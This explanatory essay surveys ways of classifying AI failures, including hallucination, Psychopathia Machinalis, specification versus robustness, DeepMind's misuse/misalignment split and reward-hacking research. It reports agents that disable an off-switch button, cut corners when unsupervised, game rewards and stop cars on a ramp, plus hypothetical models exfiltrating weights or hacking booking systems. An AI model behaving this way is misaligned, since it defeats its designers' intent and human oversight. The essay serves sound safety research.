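# Classifying AI failures by their origin in training and internal mechanism

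## Symptoms, causes and human names for AI failures

An artificial intelligence (AI) system fails when its output or action departs from what its designers or users intended. People often name such failures after human ones. They say that a chatbot "hallucinates" when it states a falsehood and "deceives" when it misleads its user. Another way to classify failures is by their cause, which may be the goal that developers set in training, the training data, the reward, a change in conditions, an attacker, or a computation inside the system.

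The two approaches can classify the same failure differently because one visible failure can have several causes. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

A model may give a wrong date for several reasons. The date may have appeared only once in its training text, or never. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows that next-word training cannot avoid errors on facts that lack repeated support in the training text. Giving the model a database to search would help. Another possible cause is scoring that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". Guessing can then only raise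 the score, and the remedy is to change the scoring. The model may also have copied the wrong date from a document the user pasted in. In that case new scoring may change nothing, and somebody has to correct the document.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which developers set in stages through training rather than by hand.

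The first stage is next-word training, also called pretraining. The model processes an enormous body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. After a great many adjustments, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. Barros (2025) notes in *I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate* that this process has no built-in check on whether a statement is true.

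A model fresh from this stage continues text, which is different from answering questions helpfully, so developers train it further. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Training then adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), so the reward model can score a plausible invention above an admission of ignorance. Rewards can also come without human raters, from a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is right or whether software passes its tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many recent gains in mathematics, coding and science came from systems that generate intermediate steps before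 giving a final answer.

The next stage is deployment, when people use the model. The weights now normally stay fixed, but the context varies. The context consists of the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, any documents, and the results from tools such as a web search. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes a reply as depending on the weights, the context, and a random draw among the options those two leave open. The random draw is why DeepSeek-V3 could give three different birthdays in answer to the same question.

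### Symptom and origin

The symptom of a failure is its observable form, regardless of cause. Its origin is the feature of the objective, data, training, environment or internal computation that produced it. For example, a model may confidently give a wrong date (the symptom) because the correct date was missing from its training text (the origin). Anyone reading the conversation can see the symptom, but finding the origin usually takes an experiment or access that outsiders do not have.

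One such experiment, which Schulz and Scheuber call a fresh start, is easy to run. The investigator opens a new conversation with nothing carried over and asks the question enough times to account for random sampling. If the wrong date disappears, it came from the context, and if it persists, it comes from the weights. This test would identify the misleading document as the cause, but it cannot distinguish a rare fact from a reward for guessing, because both affect the weights. To tell those two apart, an investigator would have to search the training text or compare the model with a copy saved before the reward stage.

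There is some direct evidence that dividing a symptom into types helps with repair. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) put factual questions to two fairly small open models, then asked each question again in up to thirty rephrasings, with varied instructions and settings. If the model answered any version correctly, they called the original error a semantic illusion. The term comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People answer "two", although they know that it was Noah. If the model gave a confident wrong answer to every version, they called the error a confabulation. They used a separate class for errors where the model never answered correctly but expressed doubt at least once.

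They then ran existing correction methods on the original questions only. Seven methods that rely on signs of uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged and about 4% of the confabulations. Methods that use outside information did better on confabulations, correcting roughly 20%. Part of the gap between the two error types is expected, because confabulations were selected for persisting through thirty rephrasings. That the model lacks the knowledge is also only inferred from its never answering correctly, and one more rephrasing could always produce a correct answer and turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion. Still, the two types of error look identical in the output but responded very differently to the same methods, a difference that a single hallucination rate would have hidden.

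### The case for human names

Human-analogue categories name AI failures after human errors or disorders, and they start from the symptom. *Psychopathia Machinalis* (Watson and Hessami, 2025) offers an unusually full set, with 32 dysfunctions grouped along seven axes and laid out like a psychiatric manual. Each entry gives a description, diagnostic criteria, presumed causes, a human counterpart and possible remedies. Watson and Hessami drew the entries from the research literature and public reports of odd behaviour. They included a pattern only if it was persistent, impaired the system's function or its fit with human aims, and had a plausible, distinct cause specific to AI.

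| Axis | Entries | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | 5 | Handling of information | Synthetic confabulation: plausible falsehoods, stated confidently |
| Cognitive | 7 | Reasoning | Obsessive-computational disorder: useless, repetitive reasoning loops |
| Alignment | 2 | Fit with human intent | Parasitic hyperempathy: the user's comfort placed above accuracy |
| Ontological | 7 | The system's account of itself | Hallucination of origin: an invented autobiography |
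| Tool and interface | 2 | Passage from output to action | Tool–interface decontextualization: context lost on the way to a tool |
| Memetic | 3 | Resistance to harmful patterns of information | Contagious misalignment syndrome: bad behaviour spreading between connected systems |
| Revaluation | 6 | Stability of values | Terminal value rebinding: a goal keeps its wording and changes its meaning |

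Watson and Hessami call the framework "unequivocally analogical, not literal", and do not claim that machines are conscious or suffer. They explicitly leave the classification of attacks to security researchers, who group them by how the attacker got in. If someone plants a hidden trigger in a model and the model later turns hostile, *Psychopathia Machinalis* names the hostile behaviour ("personality inversion") but does not classify the route of attack. The entries list presumed causes, but the framework classifies cases by how the system behaves.

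It is reasonable to want a name for an AI failure's symptoms before anyone knows the cause. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the chatbot had begun to praise ordinary messages and agree with false ones. *M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026), a proposal for standard case reports on AI behaviour, lists the labels people might have used: a sycophancy problem, an alignment failure, reward hacking, or over-optimisation. "Sycophancy" describes what users saw, while "reward hacking" is a theory about why it happened. With the two mixed together, nobody had a standard way to ask whether other models showed the same behaviour in a milder form. Jeong compares this with AIDS, which doctors first noticed through a cluster of reports of unusual infections in previously healthy young men, before anyone had identified the virus. Users and outside auditors of AI systems are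 often in the same position, since they see the outputs while the company holds the training data and the weights.

Barros makes the stronger claim that the likeness goes deeper than vocabulary. On a common view in neuroscience, the brain fills gaps in sensory input by predicting what should be there. A language model fills gaps by predicting text, so both can be confident and wrong. Barros grants that people can check one sense against another or turn on a light, while a model working alone has only patterns in text. The argument is theoretical, with no experiment to support it, and it proves little about any particular error. Prediction produces a model's correct answers as well as its false ones, so the likeness cannot explain why a model gets one date wrong and another right.

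### Objections to the names

The term "hallucination" has been in dispute for years, and *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) summarises the argument. Emsley objected in 2023 that a hallucination is a false perception, and a text generator perceives nothing. Some critics prefer "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard for the truth. Gunkel and Coghlan replied in 2025 that "bullshit" is just as much a human metaphor, and that "hallucinate" and "confabulation" are more apt.

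Confabulation is a clinical word for the false stories that some patients produce to fill gaps in memory, with no intention to deceive. The term avoids the problem about perception, but researchers have not agreed on what it means for a machine. Kim and colleagues reserve it for errors that persist however one asks. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* applies it to answers that are arbitrary or contradict one another between attempts. A model that gives the same wrong birthday every time therefore confabulates only under Kim and colleagues' definition, while a model that gives the right date once in five attempts confabulates only under the second definition.

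The term "hallucination" has similar problems. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers with the word in the title, from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so.

Tembine (2025) generalizes this complaint in *Machine Mirages*, arguing that words like "delusion" are associated with experience, intention and embodiment and lack algorithmic definitions, so applying them to a machine obscures what it did. The paper therefore defines 34 kinds of failure mathematically. Under its definitions, a delusion is a case where the model assigns its output a far higher probability than it assigns the true answer. A hallucination is an output outside the set of real data. A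 confabulation is an output that the model rates most probable but whose coherence with a body of verified facts falls below a chosen threshold.

These definitions can settle an argument about a word if someone supplies the set of real data and the measure of coherence, which is most of the work. They are less useful for sorting failures, because a wrong birthday that the model rates far above the right one can satisfy all three formulas at once. Tembine traces most such failures to the training data, but the formulas define only the symptom, which is the output and its probability, so a gap in the data and a badly designed score could both satisfy them.

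A human name also suggests a cause that may not be present. In March 2023, a fault in a caching system, the software that keeps recent data ready for reuse, let some ChatGPT users see the titles of strangers' conversations and, in rare cases, part of their payment card details. In *Psychopathia Machinalis*, Watson and Hessami classify this as "cross-session context shunting", an epistemic dysfunction, which they describe as a failure of knowing. Their table of causes, however, lists it as an implementation bug. An engineer who took that classification literally and retrained the model would not have fixed the bug.

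Anxiety is a subtler case. In 2025, Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 a clinical anxiety questionnaire. Its score rose from the low-anxiety range to the high-anxiety range after it read accounts of traumatic events, then fell partway back after it read a relaxation text. Schulz and Scheuber point out that the training text describes how people answer such questionnaires after a trauma and after relaxing. A model that merely continued this pattern would produce the same scores without any internal process resembling anxiety. They audited 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced a comparable state in one, and found that none had ruled out this explanation. Some of those cases could still involve a process shared with humans, but the studies give no grounds for inferring one from the psychiatric term.

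The names are only part of the problem, however, because a scheme can use medical terms and still classify failures by cause. Jeong uses a full medical framework, including differential diagnosis and prognosis, but sorts 20 cases into five categories mainly by whether the problem lies in the weights or in the instructions around them. In Jeong's example, one model "hallucinates" because its training data contain errors and another because its system prompt instructs it to answer regardless of confidence, so the two need different treatment. The evidence is thin, since only one of the 20 cases rests on a controlled experiment and nobody has independently replicated any of them.

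### Five criteria for a classification

A scheme for sorting failures, whatever its vocabulary, can do some or all of the following.

1. Its classes do not overlap, so each case has one place to go.
2. Its classes cover the cases, including awkward ones that nobody had in mind when drawing up the list.
3. Different people who examine the same case assign it to the same class.
4. The class predicts new failures. If a wrong birthday came from sparse training data, wrong answers about other obscure people should follow; if it came from a pasted document, they should not.
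5. The class points to a repair, and the repair works better on that class than on others.

Watson and Hessami designed their framework mainly to help observers agree by giving them a shared vocabulary, to anticipate new dysfunctions, and to guide repairs. They expect its axes to overlap and one dysfunction to set off another, so they do not claim that the classes are separate. The framework covers cases ranging from a faulty trading program that lost 440 million dollars in 2012 to superintelligent systems that do not exist, and they acknowledge that it may need further classes with no human counterpart.

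Of these, they tested only agreement. Twelve volunteers read 20 short descriptions of real incidents and chose a diagnosis for each. On average they picked the most popular answer 83.8% of the time, and for one pair of self-described experts Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.70, where 1 is perfect. But the volunteers chose from three preselected options per incident, not the full 32, and some options nearly gave the answer away. The description of the caching fault said that users had glimpsed other people's conversation titles, and one of the three options was explained as "Leaks data between user sessions". Agreement could be a good deal lower without options to choose from.

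For prediction, Watson and Hessami offer only the analogy and presumed levels of risk, and they test neither. Their diagnoses are also hard to use for repair, because symptoms and origins don't match one to one. Their table of causes traces synthetic confabulation to two sources, noisy or fictional training data and a reward for sounding plausible, which need different repairs. Terse withdrawal from conversation ("bunkering laconia") is on the cognitive axis and crippling moral caution ("hypertrophic superego syndrome") is on the alignment axis, but the table traces both to training that punished risk too heavily. An engineer would treat both by changing that penalty.

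## Specification, robustness and assurance

Sorting by origin would put Watson and Hessami's terse chatbot and their over-cautious one in the same class. Safety researchers have sorted problems this way for about a decade. According to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Amodei and colleagues proposed in 2016 to group accidents by where in the design process things went wrong. Two years later, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind divided the technical problems into specification, robustness and assurance. They hoped this would be "a useful categorisation for ongoing and future research", as quoted in the announcement *new deepmind ai safety research blog*.

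The division was therefore a way to organise research. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, then applied it to accidents. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, define three kinds of failure:

- **Specification:** the system pursues something subtly different from what its designer or operator intended.
- **Robustness:** abnormal or unexpected inputs make the system malfunction.
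- **Assurance:** people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs.

Two of their invented scenarios show why the distinction is useful. A power company uses software that starts and stops its generating stations according to expected profit. An engineer elsewhere accidentally puts simulated data showing a huge oversupply of energy into a public feed. Within seconds, the software shuts down several plants and blacks out the region. This is a robustness failure, and the company adds a filter for obviously wrong data. A year later, during a heat wave, the new version changes output so rapidly to profit from high prices that dozens of turbines break, because its objective doesn't account for wear. This causes another blackout, but the data were correct, so the filter doesn't help and the company has to fix the objective instead.

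### A test with two reward functions

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which Ortega co-authored, had already turned the difference between specification and robustness into a formal test. The test applies to reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent takes actions, receives a number after each one, and gradually learns to favour the actions that bring a higher total.

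The rule that sets these numbers is the reward function, R. Formally, R : S × A → ℝ, which means that R assigns a number to every combination of a state of the world (from the set S) and an action (from the set A). Leike and colleagues add another function of the same form, R*, which scores what the designers want, including safety. This is the intended reward, and the agent never observes it. The test compares the two:

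- If R and R* differ, the failure is a specification problem.
- If R and R* are identical, the failure is a robustness problem.

To try this out, they built small worlds on grids of at most ten by ten cells. In one of them a box stands between the agent and its goal. Reaching the goal pays 50 points and each step costs 1. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays for good. A longer route pushes it to the right, and the agent can still move it back. R ignores the box, while R* subtracts 10 points if it ends up in a corner. Suppose, for illustration, that the routes take 5 and 7 steps:

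| Route | Steps | R | R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, box stuck in the corner | 5 | 50 − 5 = 45 | 45 − 10 = 35 |
| Long, box still movable | 7 | 50 − 7 = 43 | 43 |

An agent that maximises R takes the short route, which gains 2 points under R but loses 8 under R*. Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world. In the box world, both collected high reward and left the box stuck.

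In the lava world, R and R* are the same, so R scores each run exactly as the designers would. The agent has to cross a bridge over a lake of lava, and in training the bridge is always in the same place. For the test, the experimenters moved it one cell up or down. Rainbow then scored −72.5 on average and A2C −78.5. In some runs the agent went straight at the lava, and in others it bumped into the same wall for all 100 steps of the episode. The agents had learned a route for one map and could not adapt it to another.

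Anyone who has both functions can therefore use the scores to tell the two cases apart. In the box world R is high and R* is low, whereas in the lava world R is low.

Leike and colleagues sorted eight problems with this test:

| Class | Problem | World | What the algorithms learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Safe interruptibility | A cell stops the agent half the time; a button disables it | A2C pressed the button; Rainbow ignored it |
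| Specification | Side effects | The box world | Both left the box stuck |
| Specification | Absent supervisor | A shortcut costs 30 points, but only when a supervisor is present | Both took the shortcut when the supervisor was away |
| Specification | Reward gaming | A boat earns points for entering certain tiles in the right direction | Both went back and forth on the tiles and never finished a lap |
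| Robustness | Self-modification | Whisky pays 5 points but makes most later moves random | Rainbow drank it; the test does not suit A2C |
| Robustness | Distribution shift | The lava world | Both failed on the moved bridge |
| Robustness | Adversaries | A friend, a foe or chance decides which of two boxes holds the reward | A2C did almost as well as possible; Rainbow did poorly against the foe |
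| Robustness | Safe exploration | A robot that water would destroy crosses an island | Both found the goal, after entering the water more than 100 times |

### What the class implies for repair

Leike and colleagues argue that specification problems deserve priority. An agent that overcomes a robustness problem earns more reward, so training already pushes it in the right direction. When the reward function is faulty, the agent can earn high reward while behaving badly, so training does not correct it. If they are right, a failure's class helps predict whether better learning algorithms will fix it. Agents trained with better algorithms should do better in the lava world but still trap the box.

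However, the push towards robustness works only while the agent is training in the conditions that cause the trouble. The agents in the lava world never trained with the bridge moved, so they learned nothing from their very low scores in that setting.

The repairs also differ by class. For specification problems, Leike and colleagues discuss training a separate program to predict the intended reward from human feedback or demonstrations. If its predictions matched R*, the specification problem would disappear. For the lava world, they suggest an agent that senses the lava and reacts to it, or one that stays as far from it as possible.

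The results in "AI Safety Gridworlds" show that classifying a failure as a specification or robustness problem does not determine how to fix it. The choice of algorithm made the difference in one case from each class. Rainbow stopped drinking the whisky when given a different learning rule, although the reward had not changed, as one would expect for a robustness problem. But Rainbow also left the off-switch button alone, as earlier theory had predicted, and that is a specification problem, because the reward function R differs from the performance function R*.

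### Where the test is hard to apply

Leike and colleagues wrote an R* for each gridworld, but they say that these functions do not necessarily carry over to other instances of the same problem. For real systems, they describe the intended reward as implicit in the behaviour the designer wants, and inaccessible even to the designer. An investigator therefore has to reconstruct R* after the failure, and how they reconstruct it can determine how the failure is classified. In the lava world, for instance, someone could say that the designers had always wanted the agent to keep well away from lava. R* would then differ from the reward function, and the same fall would be a specification problem.

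The island world shows that this difficulty arises in practice. Leike and colleagues class it under robustness, with R equal to R*. They also want the robot to stay out of the water while it learns, but they express this as a separate constraint outside both functions. Both algorithms ignored the constraint. If it were a penalty in R* alone, the world would be classed under specification instead, even though the robot would behave the same way.

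A difference between R and R* causes a failure only if it changes which behaviour scores best. If the penalty for a box in the corner were 1 point instead of 10, R* would give the short route 44 points and the long one 43. R and R* would still differ, but both would score the short route higher, so an agent that maximised R would do what the designers wanted.

Other writers distinguish specification from robustness differently. Leike and colleagues use a robot that breaks a vase while moving a box to illustrate a specification problem, because the robot's objective covers only the box. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), a robot vacuum cleaner that breaks a vase illustrates a robustness problem, because vases were missing from its training data. One robot can easily have both problems, and a penalty for broken vases would then achieve little unless the robot also encountered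 vases in training. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) keeps specification and robustness apart but lists safe exploration as a separate category.

The test works better for failures that come from training data. Arnold and Toner imagine a skin-cancer app that misses cancers on dark skin because its developers trained it mainly on data from northern Europe. They call this a robustness failure. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe a tool that Amazon built to rate job applicants. Amazon trained it on the résumés of people it had hired, and it marked down résumés containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". They call this a specification problem. Both tools had skewed data, but comparing R with R* explains the different labels. The app's developers wanted correct diagnoses and trained it to make them, but on too narrow a range of skin tones. Amazon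 wanted strong candidates but trained its tool to find people like those it had already hired. More varied photographs might fix the app, whereas more résumés of the same kind would leave Amazon's tool with the same wrong target.

Language models are harder to classify because developers train them on several objectives in turn, so there is no single R to compare with R*. Rudner and Toner treat next-word prediction as a far from perfect proxy for responding sensibly to any prompt. By that standard, next-word prediction always differs from what the designers want, so every false or rude reply would count as a specification problem, and the category would be little help in diagnosing failures.

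One could apply the test to each stage separately, but the investigator would first have to find out which stage produced the failure. For the wrong birthday in DeepSeek-V3's answers, identifying that stage would complete most of the diagnosis before anyone wrote down an R*.

### Assurance as a lack of oversight

The R and R* test has no category for assurance. Leike and colleagues put the off-switch under specification, since R rewards the agent for disabling it and R* does not. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* treats the ability to turn a system off easily and safely as a matter of assurance. The classification therefore depends on whether one asks why the agent disabled the switch or whether people could still stop the agent.

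Calling something an assurance failure explains why nobody stopped it but not what caused it. In one of Arnold and Toner's scenarios, New York hospitals use software to direct ambulances to wherever there are free beds. On 1 January it starts sending patients from all over the city to a few hospitals in Queens, and some die in the traffic outside. The dispatchers notice the odd pattern but don't intervene, because earlier decisions that looked strange had turned out well. Arnold and Toner call this an assurance failure and never explain what went wrong in the software. It could have been an unusual date in the data or a badly chosen objective.

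A single incident can involve failures of both an AI system and the people overseeing it. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes voice-recognition software that a testing company used to catch people who sat English tests for others. Over three years, the software flagged 97% of the recordings. Human reviewers still judged more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the British government cancelled thousands of visas based on the results. Hoffmann identified six mechanisms of harm from a study of more than 200 incidents. He lists failures of human oversight separately from failures of the AI system, and notes that several mechanisms can operate at once. This seems better than allowing only one label per case, because the software and the review process needed different repairs.

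The scope of assurance also varies between publications. CSET's overview defines it by whether human operators can easily analyse and understand a system, while Arnold and Toner add control. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) looked for research on robustness, reward learning and interpretability, which tries to make the inner workings of models understandable. They say that AI safety also includes other areas. Incomplete coverage matters little in a map of research, where a heading can be added for a neglected topic, but an investigator needs a category for the accident being investigated.

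### Four areas of risk

By 2025 DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, was using a different division. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, are concerned with severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They distinguish four areas:

| Area | What happens | Their example | Main response |
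|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately has the system do harm, against the developer's intent | A hacker gets help to attack infrastructure | Keep dangerous capabilities from people who would abuse them |
| Misalignment | The system "knowingly" does harm against the developer's intent | A system gives convincing answers that it knows are wrong | Better oversight in training; monitoring and restricted access afterwards |
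| Mistakes | The system does harm without knowing that it will | A system running a power grid overloads a line that needs maintenance | Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual deployment |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or systems interact harmfully, and no single one is at fault | People gradually hand over political and economic decisions to AI | New norms and institutions |

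Shah and colleagues group paths to harm by which actor, if any, has bad intent, because they want to bring together the paths that need similar countermeasures. They say the areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help copy its weights out of the company, which would be both misalignment and misuse. In such cases, they expect developers to combine the countermeasures for both. Overlap is therefore much less of a defect here than in a scheme that has to give each case one class, although it would make a count of cases by area hard to interpret.

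The areas cut across specification and robustness. Shah and colleagues name two sources of misalignment. In specification gaming, flawed rewards or training data encourage behaviour that the designers do not want. In goal misgeneralization, a system learns an unintended goal that fits its training but leads it astray in new situations. The reward may be correct in the second case, and the failure would then count as a robustness problem under the R and R* test. Misalignment thus includes failures from both of the older classes, provided that the system acts knowingly.

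### What the system has to know

Shah and colleagues use "know" in a very broad sense. A harmful output counts as misaligned if it has an intrinsic reason that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, and that must therefore be present in the system, its training process, or both. It is enough that researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to detect the factor, even if the system cannot put it into words.

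An extrinsic reason lies in the system's surroundings. If a system jokes about death to a user at a funeral, and nobody has told it about the funeral, the resulting harm is a mistake because the system lacked that information.

This definition is broad. Their examples of misalignment include a program that rejects too many loan applications from minority groups because part of it responds to the applicant's group, and a chatbot whose verdict on an argument follows the user's stated opinion. They even include a system that training has led to "honestly believe" that a fraudulent trade was legitimate. Few people would ordinarily say that any of these systems knowingly did harm.

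The definition therefore requires very little psychology, because researchers can investigate where certain information is without deciding whether a machine has beliefs. Shah and colleagues nevertheless use psychological language around it, comparing the hidden factors to a person's unconscious biases, speaking of "bad intent", and giving the main driver of misalignment as "The AI is an adversary". The adversary description suits a system that hides its plans from its overseers, and it supports their proposal to treat a model like an untrusted employee. It fits the loan program poorly, because that program doesn't hide anything or oppose anyone. Someone guided by the label would watch the program for sabotage instead of first examining its training data.

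The broad definition also makes misalignment hard to distinguish from mistakes. Shah and colleagues count it as a mistake when a system takes a sarcastic remark for serious advice and suggests putting glue on pizza. But if a probe found a signal in the model that distinguished sarcastic text from serious text, the system would contain the relevant information, and the same advice could count as misalignment. The probe's result would still not be conclusive, because a probe can detect information that the model did not use to produce its answer.

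A model that gives a wrong birthday raises the same problem, supposing the error did some harm. If the date came from a document the user pasted in, the reason is extrinsic and the error is a mistake. If the model guessed because scoring in training rewarded guesses, the error counts as misalignment. Either label could apply if the model never saw the right date, because Shah and colleagues attribute mistakes to a lack of capability or information but also list incorrect training data among the intrinsic reasons.

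DeepMind's announcement of the paper, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), defines misalignment as pursuing a goal that differs from human intentions. Its example is a system that is supposed to book cinema tickets and hacks the ticketing system to get seats that other people have already taken. This definition doesn't depend on what a system knows, but it requires an investigator to establish what the system's goal is. That looks manageable for the ticket-booking system, but the loan program has no obvious goal apart from producing a score. The loan program is therefore a doubtful case of misalignment under the announcement's definition, though it is a clear one under the paper's.

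## Failures caused by the reward signal

The loan program's training is easier to examine than its knowledge or goals, because somebody chose the signal that the training procedure maximised. Asking about its knowledge or goals also does not settle how to classify it. The signal can be at fault even when the data are accurate and conditions never change. Reward exploitation, also called reward hacking or specification gaming, means scoring well on the reward function in a way that defeats its purpose.

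### From proxy to exploit

Developers cannot train on the intended reward, so they use a proxy, a reward function that stands in for it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a proxy as misspecified if it does not rank outputs in the same order as the intended reward. This definition is narrower than the R and R* test, under which any difference between the two functions counts as misspecification.

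Training then pushes the proxy score up. At first this usually improves the system, because outputs that score well tend to be good. Later the system produces outputs unlike those developers used to build the proxy, and superficial signs of quality can start to determine the score. More training can then raise the proxy score while the intended reward falls.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, produced a failure of this kind in a traffic simulator. A learning agent controlled a car that had to join a highway from a ramp, among simulated human drivers. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded the agent for the average speed of the cars. Smaller models learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger models learned to stop on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway no longer had to make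 room, but the passengers on the ramp made no progress.

A hypothetical example shows why stopping earns a higher reward. Suppose that after a merge all ten cars travel at 25 metres per second. If one car instead stops on the ramp and the other nine travel at 30, the average rises to 27. Over three kilometres, this cuts the nine drivers' journey from 120 seconds to 100, but the tenth driver never arrives.

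### Three kinds of faulty reward

Pan and colleagues built nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting restrictions during a COVID epidemic, choosing insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and playing an Atari game. They sorted the faults into three kinds and trained models of different sizes on each proxy.

| Kind of fault | Example from traffic | Proxies | Intended reward fell |
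|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights ("misweighting") | Acceleration, which raises carbon emissions, counts for too little beside commute time | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong stand-in for the concept ("ontological") | Average speed replaces commute time as the measure of congestion | 4 | 3 |
| Too narrow a scope | A city monitors speed only on highways and pushes congestion onto local streets | 1 | 1 |

This subdivision is useful for repair. An engineer would fix the first kind by changing a number, the second by using a different measurement, and the third by taking the same measurement in more places. The counts are also weak evidence that a wrong stand-in is more dangerous than a wrong weight, but nine hand-made cases are too few to establish that, and the result depends on how one strengthens the agent. In the Atari game, for example, larger models did no harm when the proxy gave too little weight to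 smooth movement, but longer training with such a proxy lowered the intended reward.

People may also disagree about how to classify a case. One of the COVID proxies ignores the political cost of restrictions. Pan and colleagues call this fault ontological, but it could just as naturally count as a wrong weight, because the proxy in effect gives that cost a weight of zero.

The insulin case raises a different doubt, because whether it counts as a failure depends on which reward was intended. The proxy measured the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, and larger models reduced that risk by giving more insulin. Pan and colleagues took the intended reward to be the expected cost of treatment for a patient with little money. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit, the larger model's treatment cost more, so they counted it as a failure, though a doctor who wanted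 the lowest risk would have considered it a success.

Still, the experiments support Leike and colleagues' prediction that better learning will not fix a faulty reward. In five of the nine cases, better learning made the problem worse. In four of those five, the intended reward dropped suddenly once the model passed a certain size, so tests on smaller models alone would have given little warning. Checking that the proxy and the intended reward generally rise together would not have helped much either, because the two were positively correlated in most of the cases where exploitation occurred.

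Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller model that people had approved. Each of their detectors scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%. Unusual behaviour was therefore an unreliable sign of a faulty reward, at least with these simple methods.

### When a proxy is open to exploitation

If some faulty proxies do no harm, one would like to know which ones are safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, approach this with a formal definition. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in every situation. A stochastic policy gives probabilities instead, so that the agent may act differently each time. Write J₁(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns on average under the reward function R₁, and J₂(π) for its total under R₂. The two functions are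 *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two reward functions are *unhackable* over a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another never raises one reward while lowering the other. An agent that improves its proxy score by switching policies within the set can then never do worse on the intended reward.

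Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The intended reward is one point per clean room. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable if the robot doesn't choose rooms at random, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another that leaves more rooms clean.

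Wrong weights can be harmless in the same way, up to a point. Suppose the proxy gives one point for each room, but the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. The proxy and the true reward are then an unhackable pair. They become hackable if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, because the proxy gives the attic and bedroom together twice as many points as the kitchen, although they are worth only 2.5.

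Skalse and colleagues then prove that almost no such safe proxies remain once the robot may choose at random. Over all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant, meaning that it gives every policy the same total, or if both rank all policies in the same order. The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case.

The proxy that pays for the attic and the bedroom shows how this happens:

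| Policy | Proxy | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the attic and the kitchen | 1 | 2 |
| Always clean the kitchen, and the attic nine times in ten | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The first two policies tie under the proxy, which is harmless in itself. The third scores slightly lower under the proxy because the robot occasionally skips the attic. Switching from the third policy to the first gains 0.1 under the proxy but loses 0.9 of the intended reward. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum, or only those that are almost deterministic, does not avoid the problem. For a finite set of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the intended reward.

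Hackability is a poor criterion for classifying a failure as reward exploitation, because nearly every proxy reward would meet it, including those that have never caused trouble. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable pair of reward functions is far from certain to lead to hacking. The definition even counts cases in which a low-scoring policy would be very good, such as a robot that solves climate change instead of washing the dishes. Training a robot to wash dishes is unlikely to produce that policy.

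An investigator needs evidence that the system exploited the proxy, meaning that it changed from one policy to another and its proxy score rose while the intended reward fell. Whether a change meets this test depends on the starting policy. A robot that used to do nothing and now cleans the attic has improved under both rewards, although it ends up with the same policy as the robot that lost 0.9 points.

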